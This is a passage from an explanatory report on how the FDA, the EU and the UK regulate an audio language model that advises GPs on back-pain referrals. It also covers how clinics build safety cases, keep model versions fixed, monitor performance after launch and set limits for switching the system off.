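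**Independent review.** The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling list the information the software needs, describe in plain language how the developer built and tested the algorithm, and report clinical study results, so that a doctor can judge how well it would work for their patients. The output should also flag missing or unexpected information.

The FDA gives the example of software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and summarised its performance. The FDA regards it as a device because doctors could not see which information from the record it used, how the training and test data were divided, or what had influenced each recommendation.

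An audio language model could easily fail in the same way. Its maker may not disclose the training data, and the list of findings on the GP's screen doesn't show whether the patient's voice affected the advice. But the FDA accepts other ways of enabling review, so a developer with strong test results might persuade it.

Criterion 4 concerns whether the maker designed the software for independent review, not whether doctors who review it catch its errors. The FDA says only that some developers may need usability testing. A system could meet the criterion and still lead GPs to accept wrong advice as often as doctors did in the experiments on automation bias.

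### Urgent decisions and advice to patients

The FDA contrasts its chronic back-pain example with software that recommends care for acute back pain after an injury, where the patient may need treatment at once. That software is a device because the professional probably won't have time to review the basis for the recommendation. Software that analyses patient information to detect a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and raise an alarm is also a device.

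The back-pain system's same-day alert is therefore probably a device function, even if its other outputs are not. Excluding patients with danger signs from the intended use doesn't change this, because the system still has to detect such patients when they use it anyway. The FDA has a separate policy for reviewing the device function of a product that also has non-device functions.

A developer could avoid that review by removing the alert, but a patient might then tell the tablet about new bladder trouble and nobody would respond. It would be safer to seek authorisation for the alert, or to have a nurse ask about danger signs before handing over the tablet.

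Software that gives recommendations to patients or their caregivers also meets the definition of a device, although the FDA does not enforce the rules for some low-risk products. A patient can talk to a tablet without triggering this rule, as long as only the GP receives the recommendation. The software is giving the patient a recommendation if the tablet answers "Do I need a fusion?" or an automated phone line tells a caller that their back pain can wait.

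The FDA cleared a conversational system from UpDoc in December 2025, according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review. A language model handles the conversation, but a fixed protocol determines the output, and a clinician supervises. A back-pain system could follow this precedent with the same structure, using an audio model to conduct the interview and published referral rules to produce the recommendation.

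If the back-pain system qualifies for the FDA's leniency, the agency won't check its accuracy or its results for patients with strong accents before GPs start using it. The developer and the clinic would have to demand those tests themselves.

### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA is considering a more specific approach to generative AI. In a discussion paper dated August 18, 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency asks for comments on 26 questions. The paper is not guidance or even draft guidance, and the FDA has not said whether it has the legal authority for everything in it. The paper also doesn't settle which software counts as a device, as the law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

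The software's risk depends on what it does and how bad the consequences could be if someone relied on a wrong output. What it does can range from giving information, through directing someone towards an action, to acting under supervision and acting alone. In the FDA's examples, as given by Innolitics, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk, but telling someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high-risk, even though the software only provides information. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make such advice less directive.

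The FDA would judge each function separately, and the back-pain system's functions might rank like this:

| Function | Activity | Possible consequence of an error |
|---|---|---|
| List of findings | Gives information | The GP overlooks a numb foot |
| Refer to a surgeon | Directs action | An unnecessary appointment, at which the surgeon can correct the error |
| Continue conservative care | Directs action | A compressed nerve goes untreated |
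| Same-day attention | Directs action | Permanent nerve damage if the system misses a danger sign |

The FDA would count unnecessary alarms as harmful too, so it would not consider a system safe if it sent every patient for same-day care. It would also assess whole conversations, because a chat that begins by giving information can gradually turn into advice.

**Competency.** Nobody can test every possible conversation with a language model, so the FDA looks to how medicine assesses doctors, who qualify without being tested on every case they might meet. The developer would first run benchmarks, large sets of tests without live patients, on the finished product and not just the model inside it. According to Innolitics, the ten proposed areas include recognising emergencies, staying within scope, expressing uncertainty, gathering information, giving consistent answers, and performing equally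 well across groups, including speakers of different dialects and accents. The list doesn't include comparing the same case as text and as speech, so a back-pain system could pass these benchmarks without anyone measuring whether its advice changes when patients speak instead of type.

The second step is clinical confirmation, which could use real patients' past data, shadow mode, actors, clinicians' judgements of real cases, or a prospective study. The FDA says that not every device would need a prospective study and that the amount of evidence would depend on the risk. Where no single answer is right, it suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a qualified panel or with a median clinician. For back pain, these two standards could differ a great deal, because the median GP and a panel of spine surgeons may refer different patients.

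The people who judge the system's answers should be independent of both the company seeking authorisation and the developer of the underlying model. The FDA would apply the same standard to a language model used as a judge, so a company that built the back-pain system on Gemini could not simply use Gemini to grade it.

The FDA also warns that public benchmarks may have been in a model's training data. Tam and Chen's 170 surgery cases are public, so a new model could do well on them because it was trained on them. A developer would also need unpublished cases.

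**Master files.** A company that builds on someone else's model often can't say how the model was trained. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily file this information with the agency in confidence, and device companies could refer to it with permission. The file might cover training data, known failures in healthcare, results by subgroup, and a commitment to give notice of updates. Filing would not authorise the model for any use, so the device company would still have to show that its product works. The FDA acknowledges that model developers have little incentive to disclose so much.

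The FDA asks whether it could accept less certainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the company monitored it more closely afterwards. Innolitics, which had lobbied for this trade-off, argues that a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, whereas monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, writes that the FDA has suggested a similar trade-off for other devices but has been reluctant to accept it. Lenz also thinks the monitoring proposals may need new legal powers.

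For back pain, accepting more uncertainty in return for monitoring would work only for errors that monitoring can detect. If 10,000 patients a year used the system, 50 of them had danger signs, and the system missed 5% of those, it would miss two or three patients. Independent clinicians reviewing a random 1% of conversations would have about a 2.5% chance of seeing even one of them in a year. Unnecessary referrals would be much easier to find, because a surgeon sees every referred patient. The FDA could therefore reasonably accept more uncertainty about over-referral than about missed danger signs.

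### Responses to the discussion paper

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The main disagreement is over how much the risk grid should determine. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using the grid's two axes to decide how much evidence a company needs, but not as a new system for classifying devices. The Chamber wants clear criteria and worked examples because reviewers could otherwise place similar products differently, and small differences in wording could lead to very different requirements.

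The Chamber also objects to treating software as riskier simply because patients use it. It argues that the risk depends on what happens between the output and any treatment, including whether a qualified person reviews the output. In the back-pain system, for example, the patient uses the tablet but the GP sees the advice first. However, the FDA's concern that patients can't check medical advice still applies when no GP is involved.

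The Chamber would rather test specific tasks than "competency", a term it thinks could imply that software has general, human-like ability. Testing specific tasks suits the back-pain system because a high overall score could hide a failure to ask about bladder control. Lenz raises the more basic problem that developers have to set pass marks before testing, but the FDA has not discussed how they should write the design requirements those marks depend on.

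Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want tech companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. That would be fair for errors a GP can't detect, such as output that changes with the speaker's accent, but less so when a GP ignores a clear same-day alert.

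*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reviewed the comments on November 3, when the FDA was still planning its policy. Formal guidance could take months or years. According to Covington, the agency published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and key guidance only years after that.

### The European Union

Whether software works from sound or text matters much less in the EU, where its status under the Medical Device Regulation depends mainly on its purpose. Software that provides information for decisions about an individual patient's diagnosis or treatment is generally a device.

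Rule 11 of the EU Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions in class IIa by default. The software moves to class IIb if those decisions could lead to a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Referral to a spine surgeon points towards class IIb, though a developer could argue that the surgeon makes the decision to operate. A missed same-day alert could leave a patient with permanent nerve damage, which points towards class III. In all three classes, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks its evidence. Europe would therefore require outside review of a system that the FDA might not regulate.

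The EU's AI Act adds further duties for medical AI that needs review by a notified body, which it treats as high-risk. Developers must test on data that adequately represent the intended users, keep logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override or ignore that output, and stop the system. The clinic must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. A GP who had to justify every disagreement with the back-pain system to a manager might not have enough authority.

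These duties have not taken effect yet. The Act originally applied them to AI in medical devices from August 2, 2027, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and member states agreed to postpone them to August 2, 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed changes to the device rules that would loosen Rule 11 and remove most of the Act's direct requirements for medical devices.

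Other parts of the Act have applied since August 2025. They require developers of general-purpose models to tell companies that build on them about the models' abilities and limits, and to publish a summary of the training data. These disclosures are the nearest European equivalent of the FDA's master files, which are voluntary.

The Act also has special rules for systems that infer emotions from a person's voice or face. Its preamble excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from the definition of emotion. A back-pain system that only detected pain would therefore fall outside those rules, but one that also reported that a patient sounded sad or angry could fall within them.

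### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still uses device regulations from 2002, which are based on older EU law. Much decision-support software falls into the lowest class, in which the manufacturer certifies its own product and registers it with the MHRA. The back-pain system could therefore reach GPs in England without the outside review it would need in France. The MHRA plans to move much medical software into higher classes. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device regulation.

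NHS clinical safety standards also require both the manufacturer and the organisation using the software to keep a hazard log and appoint a qualified clinician to oversee the risks. Under NHS England's April 2025 guidance on ambient scribes, software that only transcribes speech is unlikely to be a medical device, but software that uses generative AI to summarise a consultation probably is. A system that recommends a referral does more than either, so registration as a scribe would not cover it.

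New features can change a product's intended use. A clinic might buy a scribe that writes visit notes, and a later update might add "consider referral to a spine surgeon" at the end of each note. The manufacturer would then need new evidence for the new intended use, even if the microphone, the screen and the underlying model are the same.

### General models that nobody sells for medical use

All these rules depend on the product's intended use. A GP can unintentionally bypass them by playing a patient's recording to a general-purpose model and asking, "Should this patient see a spine surgeon?" The model might give the same advice as a certified system built on it, but it would have no statement of intended use, no test results for older patients or people with strong accents, and no manufacturer required to investigate a missed emergency.

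People often call a doctor's use of a general model off-label, by analogy with prescribing an approved drug for another condition. The comparison is generous, because an off-label drug has passed tests for at least one medical use, and a general model may have passed none. The FDA regulates generative AI only when it counts as a medical device, and it doesn't regulate how doctors practise medicine. If the developer makes no medical claims, the model may not count as a device.

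The provider groups' proposal to hold developers responsible would not apply to this case unless the law changed. Google could cite the caution in its audio guide. The GP would probably bear more of the legal risk, despite knowing least about how the model works.

The EU's AI Act closes part of the gap. Anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of its provider, so a clinic that wrote standing instructions turning a general model into a referral tool could acquire a manufacturer's obligations. The EU's device rules do allow hospitals to make devices for their own patients under certain conditions, including that no equivalent product on the market meets those patients' needs. Regulators have much more difficulty detecting a single GP asking a single question.

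NHS England's national clinical information officer warned in June 2025 that clinics were using voice tools that didn't meet its standards. Clinics can reduce the problem by telling staff which tools they may use for which tasks, and by offering an approved tool that works well enough that staff don't turn to the ones on their phones. A GP who consults a general model anyway should at least record its name and version. Otherwise, nobody investigating a missed emergency would know that an AI system had played a part.

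## Safety cases, model updates and monitoring

A regulator authorises a product, but patients use it in a particular clinic, with its own staff, microphones and waiting room. Before the back-pain system influences referrals, someone has to show that it is safe in that clinic. They would usually do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and place. The nuclear industry used safety cases first, followed by British railways, petrochemical plants and the military, according to *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*.

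The same study protocol contrasts safety cases with compliance, where people assume a product is safe because its maker followed technical standards. The back-pain system's maker could meet every standard for recording quality and still sell a system that misses new bladder trouble. A safety case starts from the ways patients could be harmed and has to show that someone has dealt with each one.

### The hazard log and the two NHS standards

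Safety teams keep a hazard log that lists possible harms and, for each one, the cause, the controls, the evidence that the controls work, and the remaining risk. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires software suppliers to use version control or timestamps, so that an investigator can later tell what the team knew and when.

Teams usually find hazards in workshops. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* lists six techniques, several of which prompt the group with words such as "omission", "late" and "incorrect". For the same-day alert, "omission" might make the group think of a tablet that records "I can't hold my water" but alerts nobody, "late" of an alert that arrives after the patient has gone home, and "incorrect" of one that carries another patient's name. NHS Digital wants health professionals to take part because engineers and safety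 specialists are unlikely to find all the hazards in time by themselves.

In England, the standard DCB0129 applies to the company that makes the software, and DCB0160 applies to the organisation that uses it. The back-pain system's maker would have to deal with lost negations and invented text, and the clinic with corridor noise and an alert screen that nobody watches at lunchtime. Each must appoint a clinician as clinical safety officer. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, the officer's tasks may include running the workshops and judging whether the evidence shows that the risks are under control. The maker can reuse one safety case for every customer, but each clinic has to assess its own use.

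NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that NHS bodies must "have regard to" the current versions of the standards. Changes to the law in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to bind both NHS bodies and IT suppliers. Participants in the review's focus groups said the standards lacked rules on AI and needed stronger rules on monitoring after launch.

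Many NHS organisations don't meet the two existing clinical safety standards for digital products. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025) sent freedom of information requests to 239 organisations and received data on 14,747 deployments. Among deployments for which organisations reported on safety documents, 17.3% had them for both standards and 70.1% had none. Some of the undocumented products may be safe, but they have no safety case that anyone could check.

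The same researchers later looked for the causes. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* (2026) reports that NHS trusts had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time safety officers on average. Each trust had about 107 products, or roughly 80 per full-time equivalent, and most officers had other jobs too. The survey did not cover general practices, where GPs would use the back-pain system, so compliance there is unknown.

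### Arguing that a learned model is safe

*Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (Laher, Brackstone and colleagues, 2022) points out that regulators designed their frameworks for traditional software, whose rules engineers can inspect. A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from data instead. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, is meant to fill this gap. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out six stages, each with a pattern for the argument that the developer has to make.

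The table applies the stages to the back-pain system, and the last column assumes that its developer built it on another company's model.

| AMLAS stage | What the developer argues | Can the developer show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | No patient with new bladder trouble should leave without a clinician knowing, and the model's part is to record the symptom | Yes |
| Safety requirements | The model records at least 99% of reported bladder symptoms, for every listed accent and with corridor noise | Yes |
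| Data | The training and test data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | For the test data only |
| Model learning | The training choices suit the requirements | Only for any extra training the developer did |
| Verification | Independent tests show that the model meets the requirements | Yes, if the test cases were not in the training data |
| Deployment | The model still meets them on the clinic's tablets | Yes, with the clinic's help |

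NHS Digital adds some healthcare requirements, such as a response to data that differ from the training data. It also warns makers not to assume that a clinic's own past records are free of bias.

The argument is weakest at the data and learning stages. A developer who builds on Gemini can't find out how many older people with slurred speech were in the training recordings, so they can't argue that the data were balanced. The FDA's proposed master files would give such details to the regulator, not to the developer or the clinic. The clinic knows even less, because it sees the developer's own tests only if the contract requires the developer to share them.

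More testing can partly replace the missing evidence, but it covers only the situations that someone thought to test. The developer can also give the model a narrower task. If the model only records findings, and published referral rules turn them into advice, the developer has to argue that the findings are right, which a tester can check against the recording. That is much easier than arguing that the model correctly judges who needs a surgeon.

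### A safety case for the back-pain system

The top claim might be that version 1.0 of the back-pain system is acceptably safe for helping GPs at this clinic decide whether to refer adults with chronic low back pain to a spine surgeon. "Acceptably safe" has to be defined by comparison, and a reasonable definition is that patients have no more missed emergencies or needless operations than they would with GP appointments alone.

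| Supporting claim | Evidence needed | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The system catches danger signs and someone responds | Hundreds of independent danger-sign accounts without a miss (the rule of three gives the number), and alert drills at lunchtime and closing time | None for spoken accounts of back pain |
| Advice doesn't change with irrelevant features of the voice | The same words in different voices, with results for each group | Points the other way for 2025 models, and nobody has repeated the surgery test on 2026 models |
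| GPs notice when the system is wrong | Planted errors in appointments of normal length | Doctors often followed wrong advice in experiments |
| Patients do at least as well with the system as without it | A randomised trial | No trial of a speech system that advises on treatment |
| The clinic runs the version that passed the tests, and would notice a decline | A fixed version, repeated tests and monitoring records | None needed, because the clinic can produce its own |

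A clinic could therefore not support this safety case with the evidence published today. Four of the five claims need studies that nobody has done, or in which the systems tested have so far performed poorly. The clinic could still support a narrower safety case for shadow mode, where the top claim is only that the system is "safe to run unseen". That claim depends mainly on same-day alerts reaching a clinician and on the privacy of the recordings. If shadow mode succeeded, the results would provide evidence for a supervised study, which would need its own safety case.

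Four entries from the hazard log might look like this:

| Hazard | Cause | Control | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed danger sign | The model mishears the patient, the patient never mentions the symptom, or nobody reads the alert | The tablet asks every patient directly and reads the answer back, the GP asks again, and alerts go to a named person with a deputy | GPs stop asking once they trust the tablet |
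| Advice altered by voice | The model responds to an accent or to how old the patient sounds | Tests with the same words in different voices on each version, and date of birth from the records | A GP can't see it in a single appointment |
| Wrong patient | The last patient's session is still open, or two patients share a name | Reception opens each session, the tablet confirms the date of birth, and sessions close by themselves | A hurried patient taps "yes" without reading |
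| System unavailable | The network fails, or the supplier has an outage or withdraws the model | A paper form with the same danger-sign questions, which staff practise using | Staff are slower and out of practice |

The wrong-patient hazard can harm two people, since one patient's numb foot goes into another's record and is missing from their own.

Controls can also weaken each other. Suppose 50 patients a year have danger signs, and GPs without the system would find 40 of them and miss 10. The system alerts staff to 35. If GPs question the other 15 as carefully as before, they find 12 and miss 3. But if the lack of an alert reassures GPs and they find only 3 of the 15, they miss 12, two more than without the system. A safety team that treated the system and the GP as independent checks would record 3 missed patients rather than 12.

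### Keeping the model fixed

The safety case applies to one version of a model, but suppliers of general-purpose models release new versions several times a year. Developers often access these models online under a general name that always leads to the newest version. They can instead pin the model by requesting a fixed, dated version. With an open model, the developer can keep the model file and a checksum, a short code calculated from the file that changes if any part of the file does.

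The developer has to hold the model constant, along with the standing instructions, the randomness setting, the noise filter, the tablet's microphone and any guideline text that the model reads. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports that supplying clean, relevant evidence instead of no reference material reduced the share of answers with a high-risk error from 12.0% to 2.6%. Replacing a standard document search with one that the AI directs itself raised accuracy from 76.0% to 78.1%, but it also raised the share of dangerously overconfident answers from 5.7% to 8.0%. The accuracy gain is within the margin of error, so the change may not have improved accuracy.

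A supplier can still alter an online service without notice or retire the pinned version. The contract should require enough warning to repeat the tests. To detect unannounced changes, the developer can run the same 100 recordings every night and compare the answers with a stored set. If about 3 answers normally differ because of randomness, an alarm set at 8 or more differences would go off by chance on about one night in 100, or about four times a year.

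### Planned changes

The developer will eventually want to update the system. In the United States, a maker normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker avoid repeated reviews, because the FDA approves the planned changes together with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts, which the 2025 edition keeps.

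**Description of modifications.** The maker lists each planned change, how often updates will come, whether software or people will install them, and whether every site gets the same version. The list should be short and specific. For the back-pain system, it might include a second type of tablet, or extra training on recordings of patients with Parkinson's disease. "Whatever model the supplier releases next" is too vague to test in advance. The plan can't add patients with a new injury, because that would change the intended use.

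The **modification protocol** covers how the maker will collect and separate data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and release the update. The maker must set the pass marks beforehand. If an update misses them and the maker can't trace the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan, the maker must record the failure and not release the update.

The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests address those risks. For example, a new tablet might record quiet speakers less well, so the protocol would need to include recordings of quiet speakers.

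The FDA recommends comparing an update with the original device as well as with the latest version. If the maker compared each update only with the previous version and allowed a loss of one percentage point in sensitivity each time, five updates could lower sensitivity from 95% to 90% even though each one passed its test.

If a maker departs from its plan, the FDA would generally consider the device adulterated and misbranded, and can seize it. But only products the FDA authorises have such a plan. If the back-pain system qualifies for the FDA's leniency on decision support, no regulator has approved its updates, so the clinic should put terms like the plan's into the contract.

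The tests to repeat depend on the change:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New audio or language model | All the tests before patients are involved, then some weeks in shadow mode |
| Reworded instructions | The full case set as text and audio, including danger signs and incomplete histories |
| New tablet, microphone or noise filter | Real recordings with background speech, by accent and speech impairment |
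| New guideline text | Cases with a clear answer in the guideline, and cases where records and patient disagree |
| New screen for the GP | Planted errors, with GPs who haven't seen the cases |

Average accuracy can also hide harm caused by a model update. An update that raises the number of right answers from 900 to 920 out of 1,000 may have corrected 50 cases and introduced errors in 30 that the previous version got right. Clinicians should read those 30 before the update goes live, and a single newly missed danger sign among them is a good reason to reject it.

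### Monitoring after launch

NHS Digital advises the manufacturer and the clinic to agree in advance who monitors what, because the manufacturer isn't in the clinic and clinic staff can't inspect how the model works. It also advises them to have a fallback ready, because a gradual decline in the model's performance is hard to notice.

**Sampled review.** Because random checks would seldom catch a missed emergency, clinicians should review every same-day alert, every case in which the GP overrode the system, and every patient who went to an emergency department or had a spinal operation after the system suggested exercise. A small random sample is also worth adding because it can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for. Reviewers should hear the recording before they see the system's advice.

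**Referral rates.** A clinic can calculate the range in which its referral rate should normally stay. If the usual rate is p and n patients use the system in a month, the limits are about

p ± 3√(p(1 − p) / n).

With a usual referral rate of 15% and 400 patients a month, the alarm limits are 9.6% and 20.4%. If only ten of those patients have slurred speech, the lower limit for them falls below zero, so the system could refer none of them all month without setting off an alarm. A year's data on this group, 120 patients, only narrows the limits to about 5% and 25%. For small groups, playing the same words to the live system in different voices is more informative, because it doesn't depend on how many such patients arrive. A change in the referral rate may also have a cause unrelated to the system, such as a new guideline or a surgeon opening a clinic nearby.

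**Override rates.** GPs who seldom override the system may be getting good advice, or may have stopped checking it. Their provisional decisions help the clinic tell which is happening. A GP whose provisional decision differs from the system's advice in 40 cases, and who then follows the system in 39 of them, is probably relying on it too much.

Data drift is a change between the data a model learned from and the data it now receives. For example, a winter of heavy colds could make many patients hoarse, and a new retirement village could raise patients' average age within months. A developer who can't see the training data can compare new recordings with the test recordings instead. Warning signs include longer recordings, more interpreters and a rising share of "not enough information" outputs.

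**Incident reports.** Staff should be able to report a problem from the same screen that shows the advice. The report should save the recording, the list of findings, the advice, the GP's decision and the version number. It should go to the maker as well as the clinic's safety officer, because a problem that seems isolated in one clinic may be recurring in others. Oskrochi and colleagues describe an error in QRISK2, a calculator British doctors use to estimate heart disease risk, after which clinicians had to review seven years' worth of wrongly scored patients. The clinic should therefore keep the findings, advice and version number for years, even if a patient has had the recording deleted.

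Most of what is publicly known about failures of medical speech tools, such as invented sentences and lost negations, comes from researchers' tests, not incident reports. Incident reports are a poor guide to how often these failures happen in clinics, because a doctor who deletes an invented sentence from a draft note has solved the problem for that patient and has little reason to report it.

### When to switch the system off

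A clinic should set its limits before launch. Once staff depend on the tablet, they will find reasons to explain away a bad month. For the back-pain system, the limits might be:

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| Nobody received a same-day alert, or findings went into the wrong record | Switch the system off at once |
| The system failed to record a danger sign that is audible in the recording | Stop showing "continue conservative care" that day, and contact recent patients who received it |
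| Eight or more of the 100 nightly answers have changed | Confirm with a second run, then return to the last version that passed |
| A group's referral rate is outside its limits | Repeat the voice tests within a week, and give that group ordinary appointments until the results are in |
| GPs give way in nearly every disagreement | Hide the advice and show only the findings |

The clinic's safety officer needs the authority to switch the model off or return to an earlier version without asking the maker or a manager. Returning to an earlier version is possible only if the supplier still runs it. Switching the model off also carries a risk, because GPs may by then ask fewer questions than they used to. Staff should use the paper form for a day every few months to practise working without the model.

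### How hospitals test AI now

Hospitals vary a lot in how well they check AI on their own patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* describes a 2023 survey of more than 2,400 US hospitals, 65% of which used AI or predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested for bias.

The hospitals reported these answers themselves, about software that mostly predicts a risk, such as a patient getting worse on the ward. A hospital can compare these predictions with what happened. Checking a system that holds a conversation is harder, and hospitals have had less practice at it. TechTarget's *Survey* reports that in 2024 only 31.5% of US hospitals were early adopters of generative AI built into their records software.

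In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry and hospital group, published voluntary guidance on using AI responsibly. The guidance covers governance, privacy and transparency, data security, safety event reporting, and risk and bias assessment, according to *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues.

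The Joint Commission followed it with a certificate in June 2026, and CHAI with playbooks that more than 100 healthcare organisations helped to write. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, hospitals and health systems can earn the certificate by showing that they have the governance, monitoring and training to use AI responsibly. The certificate does not cover individual products. A certified hospital could still buy a back-pain system that nobody has tested on patients with strong accents, though it should have a committee responsible for asking whether such testing was done.

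An independent GP practice has no such committee and can't realistically recruit thousands of patients to test a product. The NHS compliance study proposes combining central assessment with local risk management. For the back-pain system, a national body could run the expensive tests once, on recordings from patients across the country, and repeat them for each new version. Each practice would then check local matters, such as whether the tablet works in its waiting room and who answers an alert late on a Friday.
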